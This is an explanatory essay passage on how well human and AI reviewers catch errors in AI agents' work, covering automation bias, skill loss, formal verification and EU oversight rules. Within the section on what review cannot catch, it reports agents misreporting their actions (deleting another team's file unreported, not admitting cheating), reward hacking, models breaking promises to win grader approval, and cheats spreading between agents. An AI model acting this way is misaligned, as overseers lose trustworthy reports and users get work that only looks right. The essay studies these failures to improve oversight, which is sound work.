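Automation bias can nevertheless do little harm overall. In a randomized trial of an AI tool for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, or 0.2% of the total, the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. The 0.2% figure understates how often pathologists accepted the AI's errors, because the total includes all the observations in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong 1% of the time, for example, they would have accepted one in five of its errors.

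### Evidence that people lose skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI, before and after they had started using it to help spot growths. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

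The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The heavier workload alone may have led doctors to find fewer growths. The study measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they notice its mistakes.

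A smaller study found the opposite for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies afterward. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but a tool that points out growths could plausibly teach a beginner what to look for while making an experienced doctor less watchful.

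Reviewers can also get worse without any AI. EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011) describes a study in which editors of a medical journal rated every review for 14 years, and most reviewers' scores slowly declined. If a firm's lawyers miss more errors after it adopts an agent, the firm can't assume that the agent is the reason unless it has also measured lawyers who don't use one.

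### What people add to an AI's answers

If people follow an AI's wrong answers and sometimes overrule its right ones, adding a person could make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

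On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. This gain comes from only 34 comparisons and was not statistically different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether to approve a draft resembles choosing between fixed options, while rewriting the draft resembles creating something.

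Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They recognized fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. One possible explanation is that people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI.

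Newer evidence is similar. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analyzed 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources but showed no clear advantage over the AI working alone.

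These results seriously challenge the idea that adding a person always makes an agent's work safer. As agents become better than their reviewers, the reviewers' corrections may do more harm than good on average. However, the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a firm cares most about its largest losses. A lawyer who makes 20 markups slightly worse but stops one $50,000 error is worth having. The meta-analyses can't show how often that happens.

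The design of the experiments may also explain some of the poor results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which researchers told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both, the pair did 0.30 better, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. None of the experiments assigned this feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results.

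### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, extend Bainbridge's argument by claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at looking for evidence, considering other explanations and solving problems themselves, so they gradually lose the skills that review requires. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes it harder to step in.

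The paper describes a danger that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training will favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will make the next reviewers even less careful. An agent might also learn which failures its reviewers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this cycle as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

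They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that explanations can mislead.

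Controlled experiments have clearly shown that people accept wrong answers from machines. There is weaker evidence that people get worse at overseeing agents after doing it for months or years. It comes mainly from research on older automation, people's own reports and studies of other AI tools, such as the colonoscopy study. The pathology trial and the study of trainee doctors suggest that the harm isn't inevitable. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often is also hard to reconcile with the idea that users steadily become more passive, though it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

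A survey suggests that experience with AI can make people more or less likely to check its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and asked whether they check what AI gives them. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Some had started checking after they found a mistake, while others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI.

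People also said they checked because they were responsible for the result, because their employer required it, or because a mistake would embarrass them. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would defeat the purpose of using it to save time. In a survey of 637 scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

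About 11% of the people in Kelley's survey said they check when something looks suspicious. This saves effort but misses errors that look right, such as a plausible but wrong figure or a well-written misreading of a case. The survey covered the general public, so professionals may well check more. It also relied on self-reports, and people may check less than they say.

### Keeping reviewers able to find errors

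Firms can try to keep reviewers alert with smaller batches and regular breaks, but the evidence for this is indirect. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from experiments on watching for rare signals. Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but they approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Very small batches can also hide errors that are visible only when a reviewer reads related changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it.

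There is better evidence for having people reach their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this makes people rely less on wrong advice. The practice also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand. But people may dislike it, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and a reviewer who works out every answer first has done the whole job by hand. A lawyer could instead spend five minutes listing the clauses the client needs before opening the agent's contract, then check the contract against the list. The list would help most with missing clauses, since nothing in the draft would bring them to mind. It is not yet known whether the benefit found in experiments carries over to a long contract.

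Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They do not report a trial of rotation among people who review agents. One drawback of rotating between tasks is that new reviewers know less about the work. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A firm that moves lawyers between cases every week would lose much of their knowledge of each case.

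Regular practice without AI is the most direct response to skill loss. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to try something similar, but it didn't test whether practice would have prevented the decline. The BMJ trial suggests that a single day of training is not enough. Practice takes up some of the time that the agent saves, but it also lets the firm measure how long the work takes by hand and how many errors people make. The firm needs to know both to decide whether the agent is worth using.

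Reviewers also need to find out what they missed. In ordinary work they seldom do, because someone else may find the error months later, if anyone finds it at all. Seeded errors and re-reviews can provide this feedback within days. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could help reviewers learn when to trust the agent, though none of the studies they examined tested this with a randomized experiment.

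A firm can use review times to decide when to measure again. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who take less time while approving the same share of the work, or who spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. Either pattern could mean the reviewer has stopped reading closely or has become more efficient, and a few seeded errors would help show which.

If a firm plants errors constantly to stop reviewers from relaxing, reviewers might come to expect an error in every draft and redo all of the agent's work. Bainbridge advised against making a system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce this risk by planting only as many errors as it needs for a useful estimate, and by telling reviewers afterward which errors were planted and which were the agent's own.

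## What human review cannot catch, and what can be added to it

Breaks, practice and feedback can help reviewers notice more errors. These measures help much less when the work contains no sign of the error, when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge it, when each error is too small to object to, or when the agent misreports what it did.

### Four limits that closer reading does not remove

An omission can leave the rest of the work looking complete. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 statistics projects by graduate students. About five fellow students and the instructor had reviewed each project. AI reviewers that could run the projects' code reported that some programs had silently dropped observations. The human reviewers had not raised this, although they had the code too. Rereading the report would not have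 revealed the gap, because a chart of the remaining data looks much like a chart of all of it. A reviewer has to know how many observations there should be. Similarly, when an agent summarizes 200 contracts, a lawyer can compare the list of files with the list of summaries.

Some work is beyond the reviewer's competence. Gusev and Bernal Neira told large groups of coding agents to make progress on research topics without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, and say they may lack the ability, as well as the time, to judge some results. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which is encouraging but is little evidence about any results they could not judge. A firm in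 this position needs a different reviewer, because giving the same one more hours won't help.

Reviewers can also approve small errors one at a time that add up to serious harm. *The Numerical Reliability of Econometric Software* (McCullough and Vinod, 1999) describes a share index that the Vancouver Stock Exchange started at 1,000 in 1982. After each trade, a computer recalculated the index to four decimal places and dropped the fourth. Each cut removed less than a thousandth of a point, but the index eventually fell to about 520 when it should have been about 1,099. Losing that much took more than a million cuts, and anyone who checked a single one would have called it harmless.

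An agent could do something similar with contracts. Suppose it marks up a year's contracts for a company with $40 million in annual sales, and gives every customer three extra days to pay. A lawyer could reasonably approve each contract, but customers would owe the company about $330,000 more at any given time. To notice this, someone has to look at the payment terms of all the contracts together.

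Finally, the agent may misreport what it did. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the job went well.

Asking an agent afterward whether it broke the rules is not reliable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during its tests. They did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, so a false report need not be a deliberate lie. These were cybersecurity tests, and the highest cheating rate quoted for them in The Next Web's *Every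 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* was 14.1%, over 475 runs. The rate for drafting contracts could be very different. In the storage test, the storage system's log of deleted files would be better evidence than the agent's account.

### How training can reward work that only looks right

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automated test scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that unless developers design training tasks carefully, a model may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, a problem called reward hacking.

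It can happen even if the grader wants only correct answers. Suppose a model in training has to find a price on a website. If it searches properly, it finds the price 80% of the time, and otherwise admits failure and earns nothing. If it guesses, it is right 20% of the time, but the grader accepts 90% of the wrong guesses because they look like real prices. With one point for each accepted answer, searching earns 0.80 points on average. Guessing earns

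0.20 + (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.92

Training will therefore favor guessing. It would favor searching only if the grader caught more than a quarter of the wrong guesses. The grader's detection rate matters for the same reason a reviewer's does at work, but when the grader misses an error, training also makes similar errors more likely.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this kind of training can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval itself. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described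 what both wanted because a model told only about the grader might have assumed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the same thing.

Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
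|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version usually kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it was able to keep them. In 14 other coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

OpenAI had given these unfinished versions no safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and their results do not show that a law firm's agent is trying to deceive its lawyers. But the results do show that a model can have a good record under review either because it does what its user wants or because it does whatever wins approval. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, but they may behave differently where checking is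 weak. A firm should therefore sometimes check the parts of the work that its reviewers normally skip.

### What cheating rates mean for ordinary work

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the storage test as part of a larger set. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

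OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that chooses an agent only on price or skill could end up with one that cheats far more often than another. Small differences mean less because the estimates are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

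These percentages may not carry over to an office, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating. It calls the tasks ordinary, but many real tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. If the rates did carry over, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a week would have about 8 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 80 with Gemini 4 Neon. The tests don't measure how many of those cases a reviewer would catch. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

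Evidence from real use is plentiful but weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. A model labeled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking. It rated about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. People are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did its job, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the collection can't give an error rate. It does suggest that people complain more often about agents doing too much than about agents gaming a test.

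### How much AI reviewers find

A model can check work cheaply at any hour without getting tired. The classifier that screens Claude Code's commands, for example, was as accurate late in a session as early on. But in some tests, AI reviewers still miss most of the errors in finished work.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced real bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers review 174 of those pull requests. The best systems found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that asked its developers whether an AI reviewer's comments were useful might therefore not learn that it missed most defects.

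When they critiqued and revised their own reviews, the strongest systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found 46% and 49% of high-severity defects, compared with 27% and 26% of medium-severity ones. Self-critique raised the detection rate for all four models in the study. Newer models may well find more, but the test was probably easier than real review because Pereira and colleagues kept only the bugs that a model judged detectable from the code. They conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and should not decide alone what gets merged.

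AI reviewers do much worse when the work has no tests and requires knowledge of what a project needs. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied agent instruction files, the written rules that coding agents read before working on a project. A wrong rule can affect everything an agent does there. For example, one file required a version of the Go programming language that did not exist when the rule was written. Yang and colleagues had three coding agents review pull requests that changed such files, then compared the reviews with 1,962 concerns that people had confirmed as valid. The agents found only 1.3% to 3.9% of those concerns.

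Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of the concerns that people raised about these files but only 5.4% of those that AI reviewers raised. AI reviewers commented far more on surface structure. The test was somewhat harsh, because the agents had no access to the web, while the people who confirmed the concerns could search it. Without the web, an agent may be unable to tell whether a version of Go exists. AI reviewers also got no credit for valid concerns that nobody had thought of. Still, a team that left these files to AI reviewers would miss nearly everything its own people would have objected to.

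AI reviewers are better at some narrower jobs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. A model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating. Someone who worries that an agent has gamed its tests can reasonably start with an AI reviewer.

Poor comments also take up the time of the people who have to read them. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that maintainers merged 45.2% of pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers, and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The study also examined 98 AI-only pull requests that were closed without being merged. In 60% of them, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance.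 This doesn't show that poor comments caused the rejections, because maintainers may leave a pull request to an AI reviewer when they already have little interest in it.

Rejecting bad work may not stop other agents from repeating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company running several agents on one project should therefore consider removing rejected shortcuts from their shared record.

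### Why a different reviewer adds more than a similar one

The value of an extra reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it finds. If the first reviewer finds a share s of the errors, and the second finds a share d of those that the first one missed, together they find

s + (1 − s)d

The table starts with a person who finds 70% of the errors and adds one other reviewer.

| Added reviewer | Share of the first reviewer's misses it finds | Errors found together |
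|---|---|---|
| Finds 70%, independent of the first | 70% | 91% |
| Finds 70%, but tends to miss the same errors | 20% | 76% |
| Finds a third, independent of the first | 33% | 80% |
| Finds a third, all of which the first also finds | 0% | 70% |

An AI reviewer that finds only a third of the errors can therefore add more than an excellent colleague who misses the same errors as the first reviewer. In the contract example, each percentage point of detection is worth about $52, so raising the rate from 70% to 80% is worth about $520 a contract. The firm would have to subtract the cost of the AI reviewer and of the time its lawyers spend on false alarms.

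Different models share errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. A second model's agreement can therefore be weak evidence that the first model's answer is correct.

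Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by that model together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Both arrangements used two reviews, so the number of reviews does not explain why the reviews by different models found 21 more errors.

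However, they may have come from using a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song's experiment can't separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of using a strong one. A weaker model from another company did no better than the model that wrote the work, so a firm shouldn't choose a second reviewer just because it is a different model.

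In Lee and colleagues' study, AI reviewers differed more from human reviewers than from one another. Each of the four AI reviewers raised only 32% to 36% of the problems that human reviewers had found, and all four missed the same 271. Most of these concerned the meaning of a result, the logic of an argument, or the quality of charts and tables. For instance, a student might have rejected a hypothesis and then drawn a conclusion that the test did not support.

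The AI reviewer without special instructions also reported six or seven major problems per project that the human reviewers had not raised. Many were bugs that let a program run normally while it calculated the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues did not confirm every problem, so some may have been false alarms. Most of the human reviewers were students, and experts might have caught more of the bugs. Giving the AI reviewers checklists and course notes changed which problems they reported but did not clearly raise the share of the human reviewers' concerns that they also found.

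An AI reviewer can run the code, recalculate the figures and check the text against the data, so that a human reviewer can spend most of their time on whether the conclusions follow and whether the work answers the right question. Both should still see all of the work, because a wrong figure may be obvious only to someone who knows what the conclusion should be.

### Where a proof can replace reading

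Formal verification can establish some properties of software without anyone reading the code. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

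A proof covers every case in its specification, including those that no one thought to test. Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

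One set of proofs covers a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, so a reviewer doesn't need to look for that kind of crash in those programs. They don't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and they don't rule out wrong answers.

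A person still has to judge whether the specification is right. An agent could prove that the invoice program subtracts the discount before adding sales tax on every invoice. If one customer's contract requires tax on the full price, the proof is still valid, but that customer's invoices are wrong. A one-line specification is much easier to read than the code, but only someone who knows about the contract can see that the line is wrong.

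Mathematicians who check a proof by computer also have to confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the mathematical claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira make this point about a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI said that about ten thousand agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, and checking the proof by computer took another 17. People still had to confirm which statement had been proved because the problem has several versions, and the proof does not settle the ones without an outside force.

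Proofs save the most reading when one specification covers a lot of work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system that translates programs and proofs from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. People define once what a correct translation is, and machines then check each translation against that definition. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. Proofs save less reading in ordinary business software, since each new feature needs its own specification. Nobody can write a specification for whether a legal argument will persuade a judge, so proofs will help programmers much more than lawyers.

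### The dispute over required oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and helping judges research the law. Most coding agents, and most agents that draft documents for private law firms, are not classed as high-risk.

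Under the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, these rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A company that sells or uses such a system should check which date is in force.

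In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that such policies can do harm by legitimizing faulty systems, because an agency can point to the person in charge and avoid asking whether it should use the system at all. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then let the public review the decision.

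In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A reviewer who has two minutes for each decision and no power to slow the queue is in a similar position. So is a lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline and has to answer for its errors.

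Two executives at the insurance broker Marsh, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warn that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security. They would reserve it for decisions with financial, legal or health consequences, and choose reviewers suited to the purpose. A refund decision, for example, needs an experienced customer service representative with the authority to change it. They expect human review of a tool that removes noise from photographs to introduce more errors than it corrects.

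Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which a person who approves everything without reading it does not provide. A company has less reason to pay for review when its errors hurt someone else. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never find out. Without a legal duty, such employers might check very little. A duty also gives the reviewer grounds to demand more time or better information, which answers part of Elish's objection.

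Whether a rule requiring human review helps depends largely on what companies would do without it. In the contract example, a reviewer who finds half of the errors is better than none, but the firm still loses money. Requiring this mediocre review therefore helps if the firm would otherwise use the agent with no review, which is what worries defenders of the rule. It does harm if the firm would otherwise have decided against the agent but now thinks it is safe because of the rule, which is what worries Green.

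Regulators could address both concerns by requiring companies to measure how many errors their reviewers find, for example by planting errors in the work they review, before the companies rely on human oversight to justify a high-risk system. This would come close to meeting Green's demand for evidence and would give the word "effective" in Article 14 a testable meaning. The measurement would cost money, and small companies might struggle to collect enough cases for a useful estimate.
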